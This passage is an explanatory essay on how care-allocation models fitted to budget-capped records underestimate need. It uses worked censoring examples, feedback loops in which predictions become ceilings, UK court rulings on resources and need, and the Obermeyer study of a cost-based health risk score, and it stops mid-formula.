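# Underestimation of Need in Allocation Models Trained on Budget-Limited Decisions

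## Need, provision and the records that allocation models learn from

Hospitals, insurers and public care agencies use allocation models to help decide who gets care first, how many nurses a ward should have on shift, and how much support a person may have at home. An allocation model is a formula or computer program that turns recorded facts about a person, such as age, diagnoses and whether they can wash unaided, into a score, a category or a sum of money. Developers commonly base the formula on what similar people received in the past or what their care cost. If money or staff were short at the time, the records show less care than people needed, and a formula built on them will tend to underestimate the next person's need too. Because these errors are mostly underestimates, adding more cases does not average them out.

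Some allocation models use machine learning, but many are ordinary regressions, scoring sheets or sets of rules. All of them can underestimate need, because the problem starts in the records they are based on.

### Need, demand, provision and spending

In a hypothetical case, an older woman who lives alone after a stroke needs 20 hours of help a week to keep clean, eat properly and leave the house once a week. She asks for 15, partly because a neighbour has told her that nobody gets 20. Her council approves 10, but the home-care agency is short of staff and provides only 8. At £25 an hour, the council pays £200 a week.

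Need is the amount of care or support a person requires to reach a stated standard, whatever the budget. Her need is 20 hours. The standard has to be stated because a lower one, such as bare survival, would give a smaller number. Her demand is the 15 hours she asks for. Provision is the care a person is approved for or actually gets. She is approved for 10 hours and gets 8, and it matters which figure a database holds. Spending is provision multiplied by price. If the agency raises its rate to £30, spending on her goes up to £240, but she still gets 8 hours.

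Health economists draw similar but not identical distinctions. In *Need, demand, supply in health care*, Rodriguez Santana, Mason and colleagues define need as the capacity to benefit from appropriate care, excluding care known to be poor value for money. Their definition therefore includes a judgement about cost, which a definition by stated standard does not. They also point out that studies that infer demand from spending and activity capture only observed demand. The figures miss patients whose doctors refuse a referral and patients who never noticed their illness. They can also be too high, because doctors sometimes order tests and follow-up appointments that nobody needed.

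In 1972, Bradshaw published a scheme that separates four kinds of need, none of which he thought sufficient alone. Normative need is what professional standards prescribe, felt need is what the person thinks she needs, and expressed need is what she asks for. Comparative need is what one infers for a person without services by looking at similar people who have them. A model fitted to past provision in effect estimates comparative need, so its estimates depend entirely on what the comparison group received.

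In real cases, the amount does not always fall at each step as it did for the woman. For *Decisions, Decisions* (2025), Kenny, Nguyen and colleagues sat in on meetings in which 20 older people in South-East Queensland chose services with a home-care provider, and compared the results with what public assessors had recommended. For one person, the recommended services would have cost A$6,562 a month. The approved package level was worth A$4,317 before a dementia supplement, and the package on offer while the person waited for the approved one was worth A$1,309. Yet of the 19 people with usable figures, nine had approval for a package worth more than the recommended services, and ten for one worth less. Australia's packages came in four fixed sizes, so some mismatch in both directions is expected. The sample is tiny and comes from one provider, but it rules out the assumption that every record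 of provision lies below need.

### How a model takes on its labels

To fit a model, a developer assembles past cases. Each has a set of features (the recorded facts) and a label, the recorded value that the developer fits the model to predict. Fitting means adjusting the weights in the formula until its predictions lie as close as possible to the labels. If the developer measures closeness by the squared difference, the best possible prediction has a simple form:

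f(x) = the average of Y among people with features x

Y is the label. Need, which would be Y* in the notation of *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), does not appear on the right-hand side. Suppose a thousand women much like the one above needed 20 hours on average, and their councils approved 10 on average. A well-fitted model predicts 10. Adding ten thousand more cases will make this estimate more precise. The model will also test as accurate on cases held back from fitting, because those cases have the same kind of label.

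*Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes labels, which machine-learning researchers often call the "ground truth", as what models learn to replicate. Very often the label is a proxy for something nobody measured. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of using the cost of medical care in place of medical need, as a well-known American care-management algorithm did. Guerdan and colleagues also point out that past decisions can alter both the label and what it stands for. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme raises the cost of her care and may improve her health, so her recorded spending can be high even though her need has since fallen.

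Ceccon and colleagues tested how much harm bad labels do, using seven datasets from research on algorithmic fairness. They changed a share of the favourable labels in a disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones, never the reverse, then trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered data. Bad labels did more damage than leaving members of the group out of the training data, particularly when other features revealed who belonged to the group. None of the datasets concerned care budgets, and the design relied on a clean set of test labels, which a care agency seldom has.

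The same is true without machine learning, since a regression of past care costs on disability scores is fitted in the way just described. Points systems fit that description less clearly. *Indicative and agreed personal budgets for older people*, by Burke and Hancock, describes one English council's questionnaire, which awards up to 423 points for the help a person lacks with eating, washing, going out and so on. In January 2019 each point was worth £147.11 a year, up to a ceiling of £26,000. The council drew up the questionnaire in workshops with service users, carers and staff, so past care packages did not obviously determine the points. It updates the value of a point each year from the prices it pays for care. Other councils used a commercial tool that models the statistical relationship between needs and costs, and so reflects past spending much more directly. Burke and Hancock cite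 a 2012 survey in which 59% of the 138 responding English councils used points and 13% used that tool. They also note that some councils adjust the results so that all the budgets together fit the money available. The formula then builds in the budget limit, even if the labels are perfect.

A rule set reflects past allocation decisions if its designers chose the cut-offs to match them, but it need not if they worked from a clinical standard. Outsiders cannot always find out which method the designers used. Australia's health department says its Integrated Assessment Tool, which sorts older people into eight levels of home-care funding, is a rules-based algorithm and not machine learning. But Davy reports in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that the government has not released the tool's technical specifications.

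The choice of record can matter as much as the choice of method. For some 2,250 older people funded by the English council, the points formula gave first-estimate budgets totalling £46.3 million. The budgets agreed after care planning came to £37.6 million, and the care delivered cost £42.6 million at an annual rate. A developer could use any of these three amounts as the training label, and the resulting models' total predictions for the same people would differ by up to 23%. Delivered care cost more than agreed care, the opposite of what happened to the woman with 8 hours. Burke and Hancock could not establish why, but suggest that needs may have changed or unexpected costs may have arisen after the council set the budget.

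### Three families of model

Triage models sort people by urgency to determine who is seen first. Acuity models estimate how much nursing or care work each person's condition requires, and managers add up the estimates to set staffing. Eligibility and budget-setting models determine whether a person qualifies for a service and how much of it the payer will fund.

| Family | Label commonly used | How a budget can enter the label |
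|---|---|---|
| Triage | Urgency category that a nurse or doctor recorded; whether the hospital later admitted the patient | Staff may reserve the top categories when beds are full; admission needs a free bed |
| Acuity | Hours of care that staff logged; workload scores that nurses assigned | Logged hours cannot exceed the hours on the rota; work that nobody had time for may go unrecorded |
| Eligibility and budget-setting | Past care packages; spending; assessors' recommendations; length of stay | Caps, thresholds and waiting lists; prices; requests that staff trimmed in advance |

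The last column lists only possibilities. A triage nurse who picks a category in the first few minutes may not know what the patient's care will cost, whereas an agreed care package may have gone through a manager and a funding panel before anyone entered it in the database.

### How budgets get into the records

*Thinking about rationing*, a guide by Maybin and Klein from the King's Fund, an English health think tank, lists six forms of rationing: denial, selection (which includes raising the threshold for treatment), delay, deterrence, deflection to another service, and dilution. These leave different traces in data. A denied request may be recorded as a zero, while a person deterred from applying leaves no record. Dilution is hard to detect because the record can look complete. For example, a database that counts visits will show no change when a council cuts a visit from 30 minutes to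 15.

An explicit cap is the most visible way for a budget limit to enter the records. In the English council's formula, about 177 of the 423 possible points are enough to reach the £26,000 ceiling, and anyone with greater needs should get the same amount. In practice a few budgets exceeded the ceiling, for reasons Burke and Hancock could not determine. Australia's top package level also worked as a cap.

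Waiting lists reduce the amount of care on record without anyone deciding that the person needs less. Seven of the 20 Queenslanders were offered a smaller interim package because none was available at their approved level. Their recommended services averaged A$2,308 a month and their approved packages A$2,178, but the interim packages averaged A$825. For this group, a model fitted to approvals would predict close to the recommended amount, and one fitted to offers would predict about a third of it.

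Thresholds can affect the definition of need itself. According to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British social research charity, official guidance from 1991 on the reform of community care defined need with reference to agencies' policies, priorities and resources. Under such a definition, a council that raises its threshold has fewer people in need on paper. Assessment forms that use this definition therefore can't provide an independent check on the budget.

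Underestimated need is hardest to detect when staff ask only for what they expect to get. Age UK's *Social workers reveal the extent of social care meltdown* (2017) reports an online survey of 469 social workers and other care assessors in England. One respondent described sending reduced packages to the funding panel in the hope of getting some support "as opposed to none", and 68% felt that their authority expected them to cut packages because of cost. People chose whether to answer, and a coalition campaigning for more funding supported the survey, so the percentage is a poor guide to how common the pressure was. The practice itself is well described. Brown, in *The funding panel seems to forget there is a person waiting*, writes as a social worker in a council where every request for support must go to a panel unless it is for a decrease. Asking for more support there takes time and argument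 that asking for less does not.

Norwegian research finds the same pattern earlier in the process, when needs are assessed. Pedersen, Skinner and Sogstad (2024), in *Needs assessment in long-term care*, review earlier studies in which assessment depended more on the supply of services than on people's needs. In one 2018 study, the officials who allocate care worked throughout the assessment to fit older people's needs to low-cost services, and lost sight of some needs. *Contested involvement of family members in service allocation processes in long-term care* describes officials who made sure that relatives had realistic expectations, to prevent complaints. This can reduce what families request. If the council has talked a family down from 20 hours to 15 before anyone fills in a form, comparing requests with approvals will not recover the missing 5.

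The most direct evidence that a budget changes what professionals write down comes from Ireland. Keogh, Pierse and colleagues (2021), in *Resource allocation across the dementia continuum*, asked 24 health and social care professionals to choose services for six written cases of dementia, from mild to severe. In the first round, the costs were hidden and there was no spending limit. In the second, participants considered the same cases but saw the costs and had a fixed monthly budget for all six. They said this budget roughly matched current resources, and many of them overspent it. Average packages for the six cases came to €25,421 a month in the first round and €9,684 in the second, a fall of 62%.

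Two details of the result affect what a model would learn from such packages. Each case kept nearly the same share of the total (the mildest went from 8.4% to 7.9%), so the ordering of cases stayed roughly the same while the amounts fell sharply. The cuts also varied by service, with spending on day care falling by 82% and on home support by 60%. The even spread across cases may be an artefact of the exercise. One participant remarked that in real life two of the cases might have gone on a waiting list.

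The unlimited packages are also an imperfect measure of need. Participants admitted afterwards to "giving too much because it was available", and since everyone did the unlimited round first, they had no smaller package to start from. Keogh and colleagues conclude that the right level is probably below the unlimited one, though all participants thought the limited one was far too low. The same group measured the gap in hours in a pilot, *Exploratory pilot study on resource allocation along the dementia continuum* (Pierse, Keogh and colleagues, 2022). Five professionals recommended 27.4 hours of home help a week without a budget and 16.8 with one for the last months that a person with severe dementia could stay at home.

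### Whether a given label is cost-shaped

A label is cost-shaped if a budget, a price or a shortage of capacity has affected its value. This has to be shown case by case, with evidence that the recorded value would have been different for the same person had there been more money or more staff. A tight budget alone is not enough to show this.

Records also differ from need for reasons other than budgets. In the Age UK survey, the reason social workers gave most often for reducing a package was a change in the person's needs, ahead of budget pressure. The Queensland assessors made 172 recommendations, of which 77 came up in the meetings with the provider, and recipients got 44 services or items. Money explains some of that gap, but the provider's representative also worked from a standard list, and people have preferences. Records can also lack detail because nobody had time to write them.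 Ethier, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Tensions experienced by case managers working in home care for older adults*, found that case managers in Quebec often put direct care ahead of paperwork and reported the bare minimum. In *When standards fall short*, an administrator in Norway told Tingvold, Hellesø and colleagues (2026) that two applications that look alike can lead to completely different decisions once the applicants' living conditions and available help are known. A model without those facts will misjudge both people, even if the budget had no effect on the decisions.

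For the woman after her stroke, the answer depends on which number the developer uses. The 8 hours she received were limited by resources, because the agency lacked staff. The 10 the council approved were also limited by resources if it would have approved more with a larger budget. The developer would have to ask the council about this or infer it from a year when the budget was larger. Her own request for 15 partly reflects what the neighbour told her about other people's packages. The assessor's figure of 20 is a usable measure of her need only if the assessor wrote it down before thinking about the panel.

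## One-sided error and the arithmetic of capped labels

When a limit on past care has held labels down, the error in a model fitted to them follows a simple formula based on how many people needed more than the limit allowed and how much more they needed. Agencies rarely know either number, but the formula still shows which checks can detect the error.

### From a cap to a bias

Write N for a person's need, X for the recorded features and f(X) for the model's prediction. The model has under-provision bias if

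average of [f(X) − N] < 0

where the average covers everyone the agency assesses with the model. A model with this bias may still predict too much for some people.

Suppose a council gives people the hours they need up to a cap, B, and nothing beyond it. The label is then the smaller of the two amounts:

Y = min(N, B)

Statisticians call this censoring: the database holds the capped value whenever the true value lies above the cap. Since a well-fitted model predicts the average label, its average error is

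average of [f(X) − N] = −average of [max(N − B, 0)]

The term max(N − B, 0) is the number of hours by which a person's need exceeds the cap, or zero if it doesn't. It is never negative, so nothing offsets the shortfalls. The size of the bias is the share of people whose need exceeds the cap multiplied by their average excess.

In a simple example, the features distinguish two types of people. Type A people need 10 or 20 hours of help a week and type B people need 20 or 40, with both amounts equally common in each type. The cap is 25 hours. Nobody in type A reaches it, so their records average 15 hours, which matches their mean need. In type B, people who need 20 hours get 20 and people who need 40 get 25, so their records average 22.5 hours although their mean need is 30. The average is 7.5 hours too low because half of type B need 15 hours more than the cap.

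The features do not distinguish the type B person who needs 20 hours from the one who needs 40, so the model predicts 22.5 for both. That is 2.5 hours too many for the first and 17.5 too few for the second.

Real shortages seldom impose a single cap. Panels make exceptions, and some budgets reduce every package instead of capping only the largest, as in the Irish experiment by Keogh and colleagues. Labels from such budgets are closer to a fixed fraction of need than to a capped amount, but the bias is negative in both cases.

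### Why more records and a held-out test do not help

With 10,000 type B records, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 22.45 to 22.55 hours. An interval this narrow can make the developer very confident in an average that is 7.5 hours too low.

Capped records don't show how far need exceeded the cap. If some type B people needed 20 hours and the rest needed 80, the database would look the same as if the rest had needed 26. Eren and Maglaras (2010), in *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy*, describe the same problem for airlines. Suppose an airline has 50 seats left for passengers paying the high fare and sells all 50. A forecaster who takes demand to have been exactly 50 will underestimate it, because selling out shows only that demand was at least 50. The airline may not know whether it turned anyone away. A care database has the same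 gap if it stores "25 hours" without recording whether a panel cut the request.

Varying the limits may not solve the problem either. *Spatial Supply Repositioning with Censored Demand Data* (2025) constructs a set of different demand patterns for two locations that share a fixed supply. Every pattern in the set produces the same capped data however the supply is divided, so no number of observations could tell the patterns apart. The example is deliberately pessimistic, and the paper also proves that learning becomes considerably easier once uncensored demand is available.

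Testing the model on cases held back from fitting will not reveal the error, because their labels have the same cap. For type B, the held-out labels are 20 and 25, and the prediction of 22.5 misses each by 2.5 hours, once in each direction, so the average error is zero. For type A, the labels are 10 and 20, and the prediction of 15 misses each by 5 hours. The model looks twice as accurate for type B as for type A on this test because the cap has brought the type B labels closer together, which makes them easier to predict. Measured against need, however, the average miss is 5 hours for type A and 10 for type B.

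A rival model that correctly predicted 30 hours for type B would miss the held-out labels by 10 and 5 hours, so the developer would reject it as the worse of the two.

Discarding the capped records makes the underestimate worse. Only the people who need 20 hours would remain in type B, so the estimate would drop from 22.5 to 20. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) proves more generally that if demand sometimes exceeds the limit, the average of the cases at or below the limit is lower than the true average.

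### When predictions become ceilings

So far the model has only reproduced an old shortfall. Now suppose the council caps each person's hours at the prediction for their type, and refits the model a year later on the new records. Type A people now get 10 or 15 hours, and type B people get 20 or 22.5. The new averages become the caps for the following year.

| | Type A, mean hours | Type B, mean hours |
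|---|---|---|
| Need | 15 | 30 |
| Provision under the original cap of 25 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Provision after the first prediction becomes the ceiling | 12.5 | 21.25 |
| Provision after the second prediction becomes the ceiling | 11.25 | 20.625 |

Each new prediction is the average of min(N, last prediction), which is lower than the last prediction as long as anyone needs less than that. In this example, the gap between the prediction and the lowest need in each type halves every year, so the predictions approach 10 and 20 hours. The original cap never affected Type A, and its first prediction was right on average, but its predictions also start to fall once the council uses an average as a maximum.

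Airlines have met a related problem, the spiral-down effect. An airline protects some seats for passengers who will pay a high fare and sells the rest cheaply. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses an airline that uses its past high-fare sales to decide how many seats to protect, but overlooks that some high-fare passengers will buy a cheap ticket if they can get one. When they do, high-fare sales fall, and so does the airline's forecast of high-fare demand. The airline then protects fewer seats, which puts more cheap tickets on sale and lowers high-fare sales again. The paper gives conditions under which this happens.

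In a conference abstract of the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a 100-seat flight on which a cheap ticket cost 70% of the high fare. Protecting 95 seats for high-fare customers would have earned the most. With its mistaken model of customers and no updating, the airline would have protected 70. When the airline instead kept updating its forecast with its own sales data, starting from 100 protected seats, the updates lowered protection to the worst possible level.

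This supports the care example only by analogy. Customers in the simulated flight switched to a cheaper product, while a person who needs 40 hours of care isn't switching to anything. Kleywegt and colleagues also note that the spiral can occur even if the sales data are not truncated. But in both the flight and care examples, this round's limit changes the next round's data, and the forecaster ignores the change.

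A shop that runs out of stock is closer to the care case, since its sales are the smaller of demand and stock. Pedregal and Trapero (2024), in *Censored Data Forecasting*, simulated a year of daily restocking by a shop that used a standard forecasting model and treated sales as demand. When the shop aimed to meet all of the day's demand on 80% of days, it did so on 50.9%. When it aimed for 99%, it reached 97.4%, because a shop that stocks generously seldom runs out, so its sales capture nearly all of the demand. Pedregal and Trapero call this blind use of the model unrealistic, because any inventory manager would correct such forecasts by hand.

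The steep fall in the care example likewise depends on assumptions that an agency may or may not meet:

- The ceiling is strict. Workers who override it upwards put some of the missing hours back into the records.
- People who need less than the ceiling get only what they need. If everyone received the full predicted amount as a flat grant, every label would equal the prediction and the prediction would stay where it was.
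- The features cannot separate the people who need 20 hours from those who need 40. If they could, the prediction for the neediest would settle at 25, which is far too low but stable.
- There is no headroom. With a ceiling 20% above the prediction, the type B prediction would rise to 25 hours and the type A prediction would fall only to 12.5.
- The council refits on the latest year alone. If it pooled all years equally, the second type B figure would be 21.875 instead of 21.25. The prediction would still head towards 20, but ever more slowly.

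*Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* reports the same drift in its own setting, where a naive learner's estimates still fell when it mixed older, uncensored observations with new capped ones. The example also assumes that need stays constant, but a person who doesn't get enough help may get worse, and the features may then reflect that.

Hospitals may face a version of the loop. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) points out that earlier work on discharge decisions assumed the readmission risk model was known and correct. In practice, hospitals estimate such models from data that their past decisions have censored. The paper examines whether capacity-aware discharge policies can correct the bias over time.

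### Four problems that resemble under-provision bias

Random error averages out. If an assessor writes 18 hours for one person who needs 20 and 22 for another with the same need, the model will learn a value near 20, and more records will bring it closer. Under-provision bias is the shortfall that remains after averaging.

Disparity is a difference in error between groups. If every label were 5 hours too low, an audit comparing groups would show no disparity, yet everyone's predicted need would be too low. The worked example has both underestimation and disparity, because the cap lowers type B's label by 7.5 hours and leaves type A's unchanged. A single cap often produces both, since groups with more people whose need exceeds the cap lose more hours.

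Selective labels arise when an outcome is recorded only for people whom someone chose to treat or test. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study datasets that count patients who never had a laboratory test as healthy. They define the label as illness multiplied by testing, each coded 1 or 0, so an untested ill patient is labeled 0. A model fitted to such labels underestimates illness in any group that doctors test less often than similar patients. A care database creates the same error if it records refused applications as zero hours.

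Selective labels can also make a model overestimate need. Suppose the council mostly refuses people with small needs and deletes the refused applications. The people left in the data are needier than the average applicant, so the model will overestimate what the next applicant needs. Guerdan and colleagues therefore treat selective labels and measurement error in a proxy as separate sources of bias, though the two can interact.

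A council can limit care to fit its budget without its model underestimating need. It could estimate type B's mean need at 30 hours a week, fund at most 25 for each person, and record both figures. Type B people would get no more care than before. But with 1,000 of them and provision averaging 22.5 hours, the council could see that it leaves 7,500 hours of need unmet every week. If its model instead predicts a mean need of 22.5 hours, the unmet need appears to be zero.

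### Right order, wrong amount

The model in the worked example correctly ranks type B above type A, but it gets the level of need wrong. After two rounds of falling ceilings, type B is still ahead, at 20.625 hours to type A's 11.25.

Some uses depend only on the order in which the model ranks people. If a council gives the ten places on a support programme to the ten people with the highest predicted need, it will choose type B people whether the model predicts 22.5 or 30 hours for them. The same is true of a queue in which staff see the most urgent patient first.

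The level of the prediction matters when someone uses it to set hours, money or staff. Ten people of each type need 450 hours a week in total, and the model forecasts 375. A manager who hires to that forecast will be a sixth short of the hours needed, even though the model ranks every person correctly. A fixed threshold can also exclude people who should qualify. If a service requires a predicted need of at least 25 hours, nobody in type B qualifies, though half of them need 40.

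The error also affects how a fixed total is shared, though less obviously. Suppose the council has 360 hours for the same 20 people and divides them in proportion to predicted need. Each type A person would get 12 hours and each type B person 24 if the shares followed true need. The model's predictions give them 14.4 and 21.6, which moves 2.4 hours a week from each type B person to a type A person. A uniform percentage cut in the labels, roughly what happened in the Irish experiment, would have left the shares correct. The cap distorts them because it affects only people with large needs.

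A cap can also put people in the wrong order. Suppose there is a third type, C, in which half the members need 10 hours and half need 60. Their mean need is 35 hours, the highest of the three types, but under a cap of 25 their records average 17.5, so the model ranks them below type B. This can happen where people with the same recorded characteristics differ greatly in what they need, for instance because some have a relative at home and the database doesn't show it.

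### Whether need has a meaning apart from the budget

A council's finance director might object that none of this is error, because somebody has to decide what a decent society provides. On this view, if the decision is 25 hours, then a person needs 25 hours for public purposes, and a model that reproduces the limit is correct.

The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, considered a closely related argument in *Regina v. Gloucestershire County Council, ex parte Barry* (1997). Michael Barry was 81 and lived alone after a slight stroke and several heart attacks. In 1992, and again a year later, the council assessed him as needing home care twice a week, for help with his shopping, pension, laundry and cleaning, and meals four days a week. In September 1994 it wrote that it would withdraw the cleaning and laundry because the government had cut its funding by £2.5 million.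 The Lords ruled, by three votes to two, that a council may take its resources into account when it assesses needs under the Chronically Sick and Disabled Persons Act 1970.

Lord Nicholls, in the majority, conceded that Barry's case was compelling at first sight. But he argued that a social worker has to judge need against some standard, and ideas of an acceptable standard of living vary too much to provide one. The council must therefore set criteria, which requires weighing what a service costs against the good it does. The weight of a cost depends on the payer's means, so a poorer council may set stricter criteria. Nicholls rejected the alternative of giving cost the weight that any reasonable authority would, because nobody could say how much money this imaginary authority had.

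Lord Lloyd, dissenting, separated three steps: assessing what the person needs, deciding whether the council has to meet that need, and arranging the services. He said that money can limit what a council provides but cannot help to measure the need. His example was a child who needs new shoes: "The need is not the less because his parents cannot afford them." He noted that the council's own tables, which matched degrees of disability and isolation to recommended services, contained no reference to resources.

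During the litigation, the council reassessed about 1,500 people who were receiving services under the Act, and the number receiving them fell to 1,060. Some of the other 440 may have needed less help by then, but a model fitted to the later records would treat all of them as having no need for help.

Later judges have moved towards Lloyd's separation. In *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012), the UK Supreme Court set out four questions: what the person's needs are, whether the council must arrange services to meet them, which services and how much of them, and what they reasonably cost. Lord Wilson treated resources as relevant to the second question. He saw arguable grounds for fearing that the 1997 majority was wrong if it had let resources affect the first. Lady Hale reread the 1997 speeches and doubted that the majority had meant to do so. Neither remark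 was binding, because the case did not depend on the point.

England's current *Care and support statutory guidance* allows a council to consider its finances in deciding how to meet a person's eligible needs, "but not whether those needs are met". It also tells councils not to set arbitrary upper limits on cost. Gloucestershire County Council's *Personal budgets, best value, charging and financial assessment*, published in 2021, quotes this paragraph of the guidance in full. The guidance also requires a care plan to list the needs identified in the assessment, how far they meet the eligibility criteria, and which of them the council will meet. If all three entries are accurate, a developer could train a model to predict need and leave the funding decision to someone else. But the first entry would understate need if staff trimmed their assessments in anticipation of a funding panel.

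The objection is right that need depends on a standard, that people choose that standard, and that a richer society will choose a higher one. Lloyd accepted all this, and even that the local social services committee sets the standard. But once a council has settled on a standard, such as being clean, properly fed and able to leave the house once a week, the hours a particular person requires to reach it are a matter of fact and do not change when a grant does. Nicholls is right that no one can choose a standard without considering cost, but the standard doesn't have to change with each year's budget. The health economists' definition of need, which excludes care that is poor value for money, takes account of cost without referring to any one council's finances.

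Capped labels are a problem even for someone who defines need by the budget. Suppose the council raises its cap from 25 hours to 35. Its policy would then give type B people 20 or 35 hours, an average of 27.5, but the model, fitted to the old records, would still predict 22.5. That prediction would be wrong by the finance director's definition, and to correct it the council would have to know how the old cap changed the labels.

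Even when need is assessed separately from funding, a formula for estimating costs can also bring past budget limits back in. Cambridgeshire accepted all of KM's needs as critical, then used a formula to make a first estimate of the cost of meeting them. It had built the formula from the payments that 260 existing clients received, attributing part of each payment to each need. If tight budgets had held those payments down, the formula would have underestimated the cost of needs that the assessor had recorded correctly, though the judgment contains no evidence that they had. The UK Supreme Court accepted the formula only as a starting point, and the council then had to check the estimate against the cost of the services the person required.

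### Labels that are too high

Money can raise labels as well as lower them. Under fee-for-service, a provider earns more for every extra visit or test. A clinician who fears a complaint or lawsuit may also order care mainly for protection, much as emergency staff may choose a higher urgency category to be safe.

Suppose providers bill at least 25 hours for everyone. The label is then max(N, 25), the larger of the person's need and 25 hours. Type A's records average 25 hours, though its mean need is 15, and type B's average 32.5 hours, though its mean need is 30. More records will not remove this error either, and the model will again pass a test on held-out labels.

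The Cambridgeshire case shows that an estimate can be too high without any such payment incentive. KM was a profoundly disabled man of 26 who lived with his mother, brother and sister. The family and the council jointly instructed an independent social worker, who put the cost of his support at £157,000 a year, including £92,000 for 14 hours of paid care a day. Lord Wilson called the document a presentation of what KM and his mother wanted. It gave no expert reason for so many paid hours, and added £40,000 for activities during which a paid carer would presumably be idle. The council offered £85,000, and the court upheld the offer.

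Unpaid care also made a large difference to the council's figures. KM's mother had said the family would provide none, though other evidence showed that they were willing to go on helping. The council's formula gave £61,000 based on her statement, plus a £6,000 supplement, but would have given about £46,000 and no supplement if she had provided a reasonable amount of help. According to Lady Hale, limits on the council's resources played no part in its decision at any stage. Using the £157,000 as KM's label would overstate his need, and using £46,000 would understate it if his mother stopped helping.

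When a database contains both inflated and capped labels, their errors can cancel out in the average. If type A's labels are 7.5 hours too high, type B's are 7.5 hours too low and the two types are equally common, the average error is zero. By the definition above, the model then has no under-provision bias across the whole population, although it underestimates type B by a quarter. Checking for the bias therefore requires averaging the error within each group as well as across all of them.

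## Spending and service use as measures of need

Health services and insurers record what they spend on nearly everyone they cover, so spending is an easy label to obtain. It matches need only if people get exactly the care they need, at standard prices. The best-known test of that assumption compared Black and White patients in the United States who had received the same score from a commercial algorithm.

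### A score built to predict cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex health problems help from dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to choose who gets them, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

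Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. They had the commercial algorithm's inputs, label and scores, which outside researchers seldom see, along with the patients' medical records. Their main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of insured patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White.

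The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. It does not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, it showed their doctors some background information and asked them to consider enrolling the patient.

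Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a score without the gap to see how much it affected enrolment. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the patients identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are shares of the selected group, although the paper's abstract can be read as giving the proportion of Black patients who would get help.

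### Right about cost, wrong about illness

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar spending. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. An auditor who compared predictions only with actual spending would have found little sign of racial bias.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than care for White patients with the same specific illnesses. A model that predicts cost correctly for both groups must therefore give Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

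The lower spending on Black patients at the same level of illness is not visible in average spending. Black patients in the sample cost more overall than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more illnesses (1.9 active conditions against 1.2). *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier conference paper by Obermeyer and Mullainathan, describes the lower spending and the greater illness as opposing effects. A developer who looked only at the averages might have concluded that the label favoured Black patients.

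Black patients also had a different mix of costs, with lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely causes of the gap in spending, including distance, transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors.

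Most of these are barriers to getting care, not limits on what an insurer would pay. The study is therefore weak evidence that tight budgets lower spending labels, but it strongly supports the conclusion that spending can fall short of need even among insured people, and that a model trained on spending will reproduce the shortfall whatever its cause.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data. The models differed only in their label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The results below come from the remaining third of the data and describe the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

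| Label used to train the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained on, but none did badly on the others. The Black share of the group varied far more, nearly doubling from the top row to the bottom. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, capturing 12.1% of all costs compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

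Doctors' discretion made much less difference than the choice of label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of the original score, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band had been picked. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by their own test the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83).

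The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

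In 2019 the plan was to build such improvements into a future version of the product, but that does not show that hospitals now use a different score. Algorithms of this kind are usually proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily count how many still predict cost.

### A gap between groups is not a measure of the shortfall

The study measures relative error: it compares Black and White patients with each other. Neither group's spending is compared with what its care should have cost. Let e be a group's average recorded spending minus the spending its members needed. If patients with the same number of conditions need the same spending, the result is

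e(Black) − e(White) = −$1,801

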